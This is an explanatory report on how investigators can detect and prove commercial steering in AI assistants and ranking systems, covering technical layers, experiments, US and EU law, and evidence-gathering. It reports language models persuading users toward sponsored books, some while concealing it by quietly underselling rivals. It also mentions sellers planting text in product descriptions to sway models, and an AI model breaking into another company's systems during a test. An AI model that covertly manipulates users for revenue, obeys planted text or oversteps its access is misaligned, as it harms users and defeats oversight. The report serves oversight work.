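# How outside investigators can detect commercially motivated steering in deployed recommendation models

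## What commercial steering is and where in a system it can sit

Commercial steering is a shift in recommendations towards options that earn the deployer more but serve the user less well. The deployer is the company that offers a recommendation system to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. Suppose a traveller asks the AI assistant on a booking site for a flight. Two flights leave at similar times and take equally long, but one costs $600 and the other $1,200. The airline selling the $1,200 ticket pays the site a commission, and the assistant recommends that ticket. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on this kind of choice, under instructions that favoured the sponsoring airlines, and 18 of them picked the more expensive flight more than half of the time.

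Recommending the more expensive flight does not alone prove steering. An assistant might also do so because its fare data is out of date, but there is no reason to expect such a mistake to favour the airlines that pay commission, and it would continue if the commission ended. A model might also prefer a famous airline because the web pages in its training data praise it. Nobody paid for that preference, and it too would continue without the commission. Famous brands may well pay the most, so a match between recommendations and commissions is weak evidence by itself.

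What separates these cases is a comparison with the baseline ranking, meaning the recommendations the same system would give if the commercial interest were absent. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, write the comparison as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The first term is the probability that the system recommends x with the commercial intervention π in place, and the second is the probability without it. If the assistant recommends the $1,200 flight to 70% of travellers with the commission and to 20% without it, the commercial influence is 50 percentage points. Qiu and Mei also point out that some commercial influence helps people, for instance by showing them a relevant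 product. Commercial steering is narrower than their quantity because it must also leave the user worse off, for example with a higher price or a poorer fit.

If payment changes which flight an assistant recommends, that is commercial steering, even if the flight is labelled "sponsored". A labelled advertisement beside the answer is not steering if the answer would read the same without it. A shop that pushes its own brand over a better rival is also steering, though no advertiser pays it. Sellers can produce a similar pattern without the deployer's help by planting text in product descriptions to sway the model. Qiu and Mei treat that as a problem of platform security, whereas paid influence calls for disclosure and self-preference for antitrust enforcement.

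### Ranking formulas and language-model assistants

Many recommendation systems are ranking formulas. The system computes a score for each option and sorts the options by score. A simplified formula with a commercial term looks like this:

score = fit + w × commission

Suppose a flight's score is its fit plus w times the dollars it earns the operator. A cheap flight has a fit of 0.80 and earns nothing, while an expensive one has a fit of 0.70 and earns $60. When w is zero, the cheap flight ranks first, which is the baseline ranking. When w is 0.002 per dollar, the expensive flight scores 0.82 and ranks first. Real formulas have many more terms, and the commercial one may have a neutral name such as "expected value", but someone with the code and the stored scores can set that term to zero and sort the results again.

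A language-model assistant gives advice as text, which contains no single number to reset. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) divides the process into three parts: the user's query, the information the system draws on, and the output. The information includes what the model learned in training, documents it retrieves, and the results of outside tools. Sponsored material can enter with any of these, and the model blends it into the rest of the answer. The wording also varies between runs, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a suspicious answer.

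Companies often use a ranking formula and a language model in sequence. For example, the formula picks ten flights out of thousands, and the model writes about those ten. The model's descriptions can be impartial even when the formula's selection is commercially biased.

### Where a commercial input can enter

A commercial input is any part of the system that depends on the deployer's revenue. The earliest point where one can enter is training. A language model learns how to recommend from example answers, people's ratings of its answers and reward rules that score them. A deployer could supply examples that always end with a partner's product, or a reward that rises with each completed sale. Steering can also arise unintentionally. Wu and Bao warn that if a company trains on users' feedback to answers containing sponsored material, the model may keep the preference but lose the information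 that it was sponsored. Removing the sponsored passages from the data causes a different problem, because the feedback then refers to missing text and the model can learn to invent information. The evidence for this layer is in the training examples, ratings, rater guidelines and reward code. A preference learned in training would remain even if every later commercial input were removed, so it is easy to mistake for one with no commercial origin.

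Researchers have also proposed selling influence inside the model. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes an auction over the model's internal representations, in which the platform amplifies selected neurons to make a brand more prominent. The number of neurons and the strength of the amplification determine how strongly the answer favors the brand. An investigator would have to find such a scheme in the code that runs the model and in that code's settings, because neither the prompt nor the training data would reveal it.

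The system prompt is a much simpler place to add steering. It holds the standing instructions that a deployer gives a language model before the user's message, and one sentence about partner airlines is enough to create a commercial input. The sentence in the flight experiment was only a suggestion. Because a deployer can change the prompt in minutes, and can add a sponsor list for only some users or queries, the current prompt is poor evidence of what the prompt contained last year. The useful records are every dated version of the prompt and the code that assembles it for each query.

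Steering can also sit in the catalogue or search results that the model receives. An assistant cannot recommend a flight that never reached it, so leaving out a cheap flight works as well as praising an expensive one. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured a related practice, advertising in tool results, in November 2026. It examined public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI assistants to call outside tools such as shop searches. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input as text, so an advertisement and its label reach the user only if the model repeats them. Of 101,363 open server addresses, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure that the researchers looked for.

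In that study, the server's own operator had inserted the ads on about half of the 226 servers that returned them, often as links that earn a commission on a result that might have appeared anyway. Such a commission is a commercial interest but not yet steering, and it may go to the tool's operator rather than the assistant's deployer. The ads also depended on the purpose of the query. Repeated queries returned sets of ads with a similarity score of 0.94, where 1 means identical, and the score fell by 0.40 when the topic stayed the same but the purpose changed, for example to buying. A test that avoids shopping language could therefore miss the ads. The records to ask for are the stored tool results and the full list of candidates for each query, including those the system filtered out.

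Next comes the score or auction that orders the options. The commercial input to a ranking formula is the revenue term or an advertiser's bid. Qiu and Mei describe ChatGPT's advertising system as using a relevance-weighted second-price auction, in which the bids and the ads' relevance to the conversation together decide the winner, and the runner-up's bid influences the price. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model first interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. An auction for a separate ad box is ordinary advertising, but it becomes steering if the result also affects the advice. The ranking code, the history of its weights and the deployer's logs (stored records of queries, candidate options, scores, answers, clicks and purchases) would settle which is happening.

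The page layout is the last layer. A site can rank two flights fairly and then preselect the more expensive one, give it a "best choice" badge or put the cheaper one behind an extra click. Design templates, the results of layout experiments and logs of what appeared in which position would show this. An investigator who queries the system through an API gets the results without the page, so they cannot see this layer.

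### Why users' complaints reveal little

A user never sees the answer that the system would have given without the commercial input. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much people notice despite this. They recruited 2,012 frequent readers of e-books in the United States and asked each to choose one book, which they would receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models.

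| Condition | What happened to the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Top of the results, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | First in the display, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade users to pick them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | As above, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
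| Chat, hidden persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat did not significantly change the share of sponsored choices, but that share more than doubled when the model was instructed to persuade. The warning and label together lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The model's arguments for the sponsored books were much the same with or without the label.

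The accuracy column combines whether people noticed any bias and whether they then named the right books. Under open persuasion, only 22.3% reported bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Under hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias. On the search page, the few who suspected bias did little better than guessing. Complaints about a persuasive assistant may therefore be good leads, but a shortage of complaints is almost no evidence either way, and complaints about the order of search results are almost uninformative.

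The models' methods help explain the silence. Sponsored choices were most strongly associated with caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Praise for the sponsored book was nearly universal and had no significant association with the choice. Readers can discount a sales pitch, but they can't easily tell when the assistant has undersold a book by barely describing it.

The experiment is stronger evidence that persuasion shifted choices than that it harmed participants. Participants could give up their book for a $1 bonus, and those exposed to persuasion kept it about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. But a participant content with the book may still have missed a better one, and satisfied users do not complain. The study also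 covered a single session with cheap books, where a mistaken choice does little harm, so its percentages may not apply to flights, loans or medicines.

### Advertising in AI assistants

Commercial pressure on assistants became much stronger in 2026. Google had already extended ads in AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheaper paid tier, Go. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by late August. In October the company reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that it was offering ads in 89 countries and that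 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

These ads are mostly kept separate from the advice. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it labels ads, separates them visually from the answer and matches them to the conversation's topic, past chats and past reactions to ads. It also states that ads do not influence answers. Microsoft places ads below the answers of its Copilot assistant, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Google can show ads above or below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, within them. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of advertising. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no working product whose maker disclosed using an open auction to place sponsored content in the generated text itself.

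Outsiders have begun to study the visible ads. One team ran 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports the team's main finding, that accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. This finding doesn't establish whether the assistant's answers are independent of advertising. To check that, investigators need to find out whether an assistant's advice about a brand changes when the brand starts to pay.

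### Three methods and the access they need

In a black-box audit, investigators send queries to the system and study only its answers, looking for a pattern that favours the options that make money. In counterfactual querying, they send pairs of queries that differ only in the commercial interest, so a consistent difference between the answers suggests that the interest caused it. Training-data discovery is the compelled inspection of the examples, ratings and reward rules that a model learned from.

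An investigator's access determines what they can do with each method. With subpoena-level access, they can compel a company to provide documents, logs and answers to questions, and can run a limited number of queries on the model. State attorneys general have such powers. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of them served OpenAI in June 2026 with a subpoena covering advertising, among other subjects. Subpoena-level access does not let an investigator trace the computations inside the model that produce an answer, retrain the model without a suspect set of examples, or run it as often as a large experiment would need. A subpoena can also obtain only records that exist, so an investigator cannot get candidate lists from a deployer that discards them after each answer.

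## Deciding what has to be proved

Before investigators demand records or send queries, they need to decide what they are trying to prove. The accusation that a company steers its users combines four propositions:

1. Recommendations shift with the deployer's commercial interest.
2. The shift makes users worse off.
3. The deployer's design causes the shift.
4. The deployer knew about the shift or intended it.

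Suppose a booking assistant starts recommending an airline more often in the month the airline begins paying commission. This supports proposition 1. If the airline's flights are as cheap and convenient as those they replaced, users lose nothing and proposition 2 is false. If the airline also rewrote its flight descriptions that month to sway the model, the new text may have caused the shift, in which case proposition 3 is false. Proposition 3 could be true and proposition 4 false if, for example, engineers trained the assistant to raise revenue and never checked how this changed its advice.

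Few cases require all four. The investigator's choice of legal claim determines which ones matter.

### Deception and unfairness in US law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement, and restated it in a later policy on advertising that looks like independent content (FTC, 2016). The test has three elements. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead people. The FTC judges this from the position of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

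None of these elements concerns intent, so the FTC can succeed without proposition 4. It also doesn't have to show that the company actually deceived anyone, only that deception was likely. Proposition 2 is easier to prove too, because the FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing and considers injury likely if people would have chosen differently without the deception. According to an outline of FTC law from NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers in New York, the agency need not prove actual injury. An investigator can therefore ask whether travellers would have cared about a hidden commission, without calculating what it cost them.

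When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so it would judge a drug advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. A practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who misled people about them would lose repeat customers. That reason for caution doesn't apply to student loans, which are expensive, rarely taken out and hard to evaluate.

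Unfairness is a separate claim that does require proposition 2. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its three parts: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers do not outweigh it. An investigator might need this claim if a deployer steers users without misleading them about how it makes recommendations.

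### The LendEDU case

The FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU shows how deception law applies to paid rankings. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans and other financial products. Kelley Drye's *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews* (2020) reports that the company advertised its ratings as "completely objective and not influenced by compensation". MediaPost's *LendEDU Duped Consumers With Fake Reviews, Paid Ratings* adds that the company claimed to base them on criteria such as interest rates. The FTC alleged that LendEDU gave higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid.

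The FTC had found emails between LendEDU's employees and advertisers which showed that an advertiser's rank depended on how much it paid per click, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary. Such emails are evidence that rankings followed payment (proposition 1), that the company had arranged it that way (proposition 3), and that its staff knew (proposition 4). The agency did not have to show that any borrower got a worse loan.

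LendEDU settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC made the settlement final after a public comment period. Deceptive Patterns, a site that catalogues manipulative design, gives the date as 26 May 2020 and the outcome as $350,000 in fines.

An AI assistant could be harder to investigate. LendEDU's staff dealt with advertisers directly, and the emails recorded what they agreed. If an assistant learned during training to favour high-commission products, there might be no such emails, so investigators would have to prove propositions 1 and 3 from tests, code and training records.

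### Why a public promise makes the case easier

LendEDU's promise became false as soon as payment affected its rankings. The FTC also presumes that an express claim is material, reasoning that businesses promote what they believe will interest customers. The company can rebut that presumption, but it has the burden of providing the evidence.

If a company has made no promise, investigators may have to prove what users expected. In *Leonard Porter*, the FTC's lawyers alleged that shoppers would mistake unmarked goods on sale in Alaska for handmade work by Alaska Natives. The Commission dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had not shown that shoppers assumed this. If an AI assistant's maker has never described how the assistant chooses products, investigators may likewise need a survey of how users believe it chooses them.

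On its page about testing ads, which has an update dated 11 August 2026, OpenAI explicitly promises, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you ..." OpenAI repeated the promise on 31 August, writing, "Advertising does not influence the answers ChatGPT provides." Users can also see this assurance without visiting these pages, because OpenAI's picture of a sample ad includes it in a note.

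The promise may well be true. To prove it false, an investigator would have to show that advertising changed the answers, which means proving proposition 1 and enough of proposition 3 to connect the change to advertising. The investigator would not need evidence of harm. If the model recommended one tent instead of an equally good one because the recommended tent's maker had bought ads, that would contradict the promise.

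The wording limits what the promise covers. A company can also earn money from recommendations through sales commissions or agreements with retailers, and it could argue that these are not "ads". Senator Markey (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had made, or planned to make, advertising deals that would affect ChatGPT's training or its product recommendations. The sentence about helpfulness is broader but harder to disprove, because people can disagree about which answer is most helpful. The FTC generally does not act against honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits, but it can act when a company does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis.

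OpenAI's technical claims are more concrete things for investigators to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the answers. Investigators could confirm that with code and records of data flows. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes an auction that aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. This aim is consistent with the promise as long as it applies only to choosing ads.

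Advertising could still influence a model's answers even if the two were completely separated during a conversation. A company could in principle compare two versions of its model and release the one that brought in more advertising revenue. Advertising would then have influenced every answer, even though no advertising code was involved in producing them. To rule this out, investigators would need records of how the company trains and selects its models. They should also save dated copies of the company's promise, because companies revise such pages and any claim that an answer broke the promise depends on the wording at the time.

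### European rules on paid ranking

One European Union rule applies whether or not a company has made a promise. Point 11a of the blacklist in Annex I of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* bans companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The Modernisation Directive later added this ban, according to a European Commission document on EU Monitor. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, describes a failure to disclose such payment as misleading "under all circumstances" in its *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*.

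An investigator who relies on point 11a therefore does not have to show that the hidden payment changed anyone's decision. But under the directive's general rule on misleading omissions, the omission must be likely to cause a purchase decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made, according to EU Monitor's summary.

Point 11a concerns payment for rank, so it is a poor fit for a shop that promotes its own brand. An investigator would also have to argue that a conversational answer counts as a search result. A clear disclosure would defeat the claim even if the paid ranking cost users money.

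A second European rule, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria for deciding what to suggest (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The duty applies to all online platforms, not only the largest (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An investigator looking into a standalone AI assistant would first have to establish that it counts as an online platform.

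Article 27 can produce a written statement to test. Suppose a hotel site's terms list price, location and guest ratings, but its ranking code also gives heavy weight to commission. The investigator can compare the terms with the code without measuring any harm to travellers. The site would probably argue that commission has too little weight to be a main parameter, so the investigator should work out how often commission changes the order of the results. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a separate EU regulation requires platforms to explain rankings to the businesses that use them. A hotel that fell in the ranking after refusing to pay more could therefore have its own complaint, and would be a useful witness.

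| Claim | What the investigator must show | Propositions needed |
|---|---|---|
| US deception, with a promise | Payment affected answers that the company had promised to keep independent | 1, and enough of 3 to connect the shift to payment |
| US deception, without a promise | As above, and users reasonably expected independence | 1 and part of 3, with evidence of users' expectations |
| US unfairness | The practice caused, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | 2 and 3 |
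| EU ban on undisclosed paid ranking | A seller paid for a higher rank and the company did not clearly disclose it | 3, usually with 1 as support |
| EU duty to explain recommendations | The platform's terms omit one of the main parameters | 3 |

Proposition 4 is not in the table, but it is still worth proving. Fraud claims generally require it, and under the FTC's test, evidence that a company meant to imply something helps show that the implication was material. Laws also differ in the link they require between payment and decision, and US courts disagree about how strict that link must be in cases about kickbacks for prescribing drugs.

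### Measuring the user's interest

Proposition 2 is the hardest to define because an investigator has to say what would have been better for the user. There are four possible standards for judging this.

**The same item at a lower price.** If a site recommends a hotel room for $220 when its own results include the same room on the same night for $190, a user who books the recommended offer loses $30. Investigators can show this loss without a theory of what travellers want. This kind of comparison was central to the Australian case against the hotel site Trivago. A site can reply that the offers were not identical, perhaps because the $220 rate included breakfast or free cancellation. It can also argue that the cheaper price appeared only after the recommendation. Investigators therefore need the full terms of both offers at the time of the recommendation. This test does not work when the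 site steers people between different hotels.

Investigators can try to show that a recommendation fails the user's stated criteria. Suppose a borrower asks for a five-year loan at the lowest fixed rate, and the assistant recommends one at 8% although the borrower qualifies for another at 7%. The company may answer that people rarely state everything they care about and that the 8% lender has better customer service. Criteria can also conflict. A user who asks for a "cheap, comfortable flight" hasn't said how much more they would pay for comfort. Investigators can avoid much of this dispute by writing test queries in which one option is at least as good as another on every stated criterion and better on at least one. If the assistant still recommends the worse option, no weighting of those criteria can justify the choice.

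Deception law partly settles whose preferences count. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, whether or not they are objectively justified, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that users were foolish to want an independent ranking. The same principle can also help the company, because an objective difference between two products is not material if it is unlikely to affect anyone's choice.

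**Later outcomes**, such as investment returns, refunds, health results and customers' ratings, measure what happened to people, but chance can affect them much more than steering does. Suppose an automated adviser recommends a share fund that charges 0.6% a year over another that charges 0.1%. On $10,000, the extra fee is about $50 a year, while the funds' returns could differ by several hundred dollars because they hold different shares. People who follow recommendations may also differ from those who ignore them, so comparing the two groups directly can mislead.

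Ratings are also limited because customers judge what they received, not the better option they never saw. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had the same limitation. Companies can also corrupt ratings. According to Mondaq, the FTC alleged that LendEDU's employees and their friends and relatives had posted fake positive reviews of its site.

The **baseline ranking** is the order the system would produce without the commercial input. If it puts a different hotel first, the company's recommendation conflicts with its own estimate of what suits the user, so the company can't easily object that investigators have imposed their own idea of quality.

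The difficulty is deciding what to remove. Many companies rank options by expected revenue, which a simple formula can express:

expected revenue = probability of purchase × commission

Suppose hotel A has a 10% chance of being booked and pays a $10 commission, so its expected revenue is $1.00. Hotel B has a 6% chance and pays $20, so its expected revenue is $1.20 and it ranks first. Giving every hotel the same commission is a fairer baseline than deleting the whole formula, because it keeps the booking probability, which contains information about what travellers want. At $10 each, hotel A scores $1.00 and hotel B $0.60, so hotel A ranks first.

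The company might object that commission is also a sign of quality, for instance if good hotels can afford to pay more. An investigator can test this by checking whether commission still predicts guests' satisfaction among hotels with the same fit score. The baseline could itself be biased if the assistant learned in training to favour partner hotels. A difference from the baseline is also better evidence for proposition 1 than for proposition 2, because the displaced hotel may have been no better. Investigators should therefore combine the baseline with price or stated criteria.

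With all four yardsticks, an average can hide some users' losses. If a change in ranking saves nine in ten users $30 each and costs the rest $200 each, the average user gains $7. The company will cite the average, and under unfairness law the benefits to the majority count in its favour. But if the users who lose are people with poor credit or little English, the investigator should report their losses separately. Choosing the yardstick and the groups before running the tests makes it harder for the company to argue that the investigator searched for whichever measure looked worst.

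### The civil standard of proof

In an ordinary civil case, the party making the claim has to show that each element is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English and Australian lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. It is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some US fraud claims require clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the two. Since each element has to meet the standard, a claim that depends on fewer propositions gives the company less to dispute.

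"More likely than not" differs from statistical significance. Researchers often call a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. This does not mean that the accusation has a 95% chance of being true. That chance also depends on the other evidence, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(steering | positive test) = P(positive test | steering) × P(steering) / P(positive test)

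Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80% of systems that steer users and 5% of those that do not. If the other evidence suggests a 2% chance of steering, a positive result raises that chance to only about 25%, which is below the civil standard. From a starting point of 10%, the same result raises it to 64%. If investigators have an email that makes steering as likely as not before the test, the result raises the chance to about 94%. Courts do not calculate their decisions this way, and the starting figure is always open to argument. But the arithmetic shows why a modest test result that is weak on its own can be persuasive alongside documents.

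## Getting documents, logs and query access

An AI assistant that steered travellers in March may have a new model, a new system prompt and different sponsors by June. Investigators therefore start by making the company preserve its existing models, prompts and records, and argue later about which records it must hand over.

### Preserving the system before it changes

A preservation demand is an instruction to a company to stop destroying records that may become evidence. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general sent one to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. They listed 11 kinds of material to preserve and warned of sanctions for destroying evidence (spoliation). The letter doesn't concern advertising, but the same form would suit a steering investigation.

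Engineers can also lose evidence without deleting anything, by editing a prompt or replacing a model. The first demand should therefore freeze dated copies of:

- the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), with the software and settings that run it
- the system prompt and the code that assembles it for each query
- the ranking code, including its filters and the weight on each term
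- the catalogue, prices and commission rates
- the logs, with automatic deletion switched off

For each frozen file, the company can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Investigators can keep the hash without seeing the file and use it months later to check that the model being tested is the one the company froze. An independent expert should watch the company compute the hash, because a hash of the wrong model is useless. If the deployer rents its model from another firm, investigators should send that firm a separate preservation demand, since it may retire the model.

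Preservation orders can cover future changes to a recommendation system. EUbusiness reports that in January 2025 the European Commission ordered the social network X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year.

Very broad demands provoke objections. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the order stopped applying to new logs in September. Investigators looking for steering can usually ask for less, such as all shopping and travel queries plus a random sample of the rest.

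### Documents to ask for

The most valuable document may be the result of an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of its product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the outcomes. If a hotel site added a commission term to its recommendation model for half its visitors, it has already run an experiment that outside investigators could not match.

| Record | What to specify | What it can reveal |
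|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Every version, with its dates, its author and the users who received it | Whether an instruction about sponsors appeared when payments began |
| Ranking code and weights | The full change history, with engineers' comments | How commission enters the score, and who added it |
| A/B tests | All measures for all groups, including tests of versions the company abandoned | What a change did to revenue and to users |
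| Launch reviews | Slides, approvals and objections | Whether staff knew of a conflict with users' interests |
| Advertiser and partner contracts | Start, end and amendment dates, rates, and any promise about placement | When the commercial interest began and how large it was |
| Revenue dashboards | Stored past values, targets and definitions | Which recommendations staff expected to earn money |
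| Data dictionary | The meaning and units of every log field, and when they changed | What a column with a neutral name contains |

Investigators can borrow wording for document demands from the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which requires OpenAI to produce every earlier version of each document. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must also provide a key to abbreviations, list anything it withholds as legally privileged and supply any new material it finds later. The privilege list matters for launch reviews because lawyers often comment on them, and although a lawyer's advice may be privileged, the revenue figures under discussion generally are not.

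In its subpoena, Alabama asks for "all documents" on some subjects and only for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the facts on others. The narrower wording suits large subjects such as revenue, where a demand for every email would lead to years of argument. The subpoena's standard format, page images with searchable text, works for emails, but investigators should request logs as database files because they can't sort a table in a page image.

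### The log fields that later tests need

Suppose a travel site uses the ranking formula from the earlier flight example, with 0.002 points per dollar of commission, and its log contains this record of one query.

| Flight | Fit | Commission | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | $0 | None | Removed by a "partner quality" filter |
| B | 0.70 | $60 | 0.82 | Shown first |
| C | 0.80 | $0 | 0.80 | Shown second |

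An investigator can see from this record that commission put flight B above flight C and that flight A, the best fit of the three, never reached the ranking. A log containing only the answer would show that the assistant recommended flight B, which proves very little about steering.

Four fields are essential:

- **Candidate options**, including those the system filtered out. Without them, nobody can establish what the user might have seen.
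- **Scores**, with each component stored separately. A final score of 0.82 does not reveal how much of it came from commission.
- **Commission per option**, at the rate that applied that day. Today's rates may give the wrong answer for last year's recommendations.
- **Model version**. If the model changed in the week an airline began paying, an investigator who cannot separate the versions may blame the payment for an effect of the update.

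The demand should also cover the time, the prompt version, the user's A/B test group, the full text that reached the model, the answer, the prices displayed and any click or purchase. Companies often record commissions in a separate accounting database, so investigators need an identifier that links each recommendation to its payment.

If the company has not kept its candidate lists, investigators may be able to rebuild some from the frozen catalogue and code, and can ask the company to record future lists. They should also find out whether the company logs every query or only a sample, and how it chooses the sample.

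### Advertisers and other third parties

Advertisers hold their own copies of contracts, invoices and performance reports. Affiliate networks, which track sales and pay commissions, can supply payment records to compare with the deployer's commission column. Investigators should ask both for messages about placement, since a salesperson may have made promises by email that the contract leaves out. They should also contact sellers that refused to pay and ask whether their ranking fell and what the deployer told them.

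Demands to other businesses are best served at about the same time as the main one, before the companies can coordinate their accounts. Article 67 of the Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to request information from other businesses that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, including the firms that audit a platform (Prighter, *Article 67 Requests for information*).

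### The state subpoenas to OpenAI

OpenAI received the multistate subpoena on 12 June 2026. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that the coalition includes 42 attorneys general. New York and Colorado are among its leaders, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The Wall Street Journal's list of subjects, which Goddard quotes, includes advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, activities related to minors and seniors, deep learning models, sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users) and company policies.

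Records about advertising and the models could together show whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. But the public list gives only subjects, so it's unclear whether the states asked for system prompts, training rewards or logs. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and received no response. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". News organisations had reported no outcome by early December 2026.

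*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced the separate Alabama subpoena on 24 August. None of the subpoena's 16 requests mentions advertising.

### American demands and European powers

In the United States, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand before it files a lawsuit. The demand requires a company to provide documents, written answers, reports or testimony. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts generally enforce it if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the material is reasonably relevant.

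A civil investigative demand gives no express right to run a company's model, so investigators usually have to negotiate for permission to query it. Once there is a lawsuit, however, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information. The judge can still limit a test that would cost too much or expose secrets.

European officials have more direct technical powers over the largest services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first AI chatbot in that category, as Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports. The additional duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services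 Act*. Four articles matter most to an investigator:

- **Article 37** requires independent audits. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* explains that auditors assess a company's measures against risks and the transparency of its algorithms. An audit report may summarise data that an investigator needs in full.
- **Article 40** requires companies to explain the "design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their recommender systems when regulators ask, in the wording of Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. It also opens data to approved researchers.
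- **Article 69** allows inspections. Under the text in Prighter's *Article 69 Power to conduct inspections*, officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and require explanations of algorithms and business practices.
- **Article 72** lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, require a company to retain documents and appoint outside experts, as Prighter's *Article 72 Monitoring actions* sets out.

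These powers are for enforcing the Digital Services Act, not consumer law in general. Article 27 covers online platforms, so it may not apply to ChatGPT, which is classified as a search engine. A steering investigation could instead use the duty to assess systemic risks, which include risks to consumer protection.

It's also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that it is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that ordinary chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads, and outsiders could compare the dates of those ads with changes in ChatGPT's advice.

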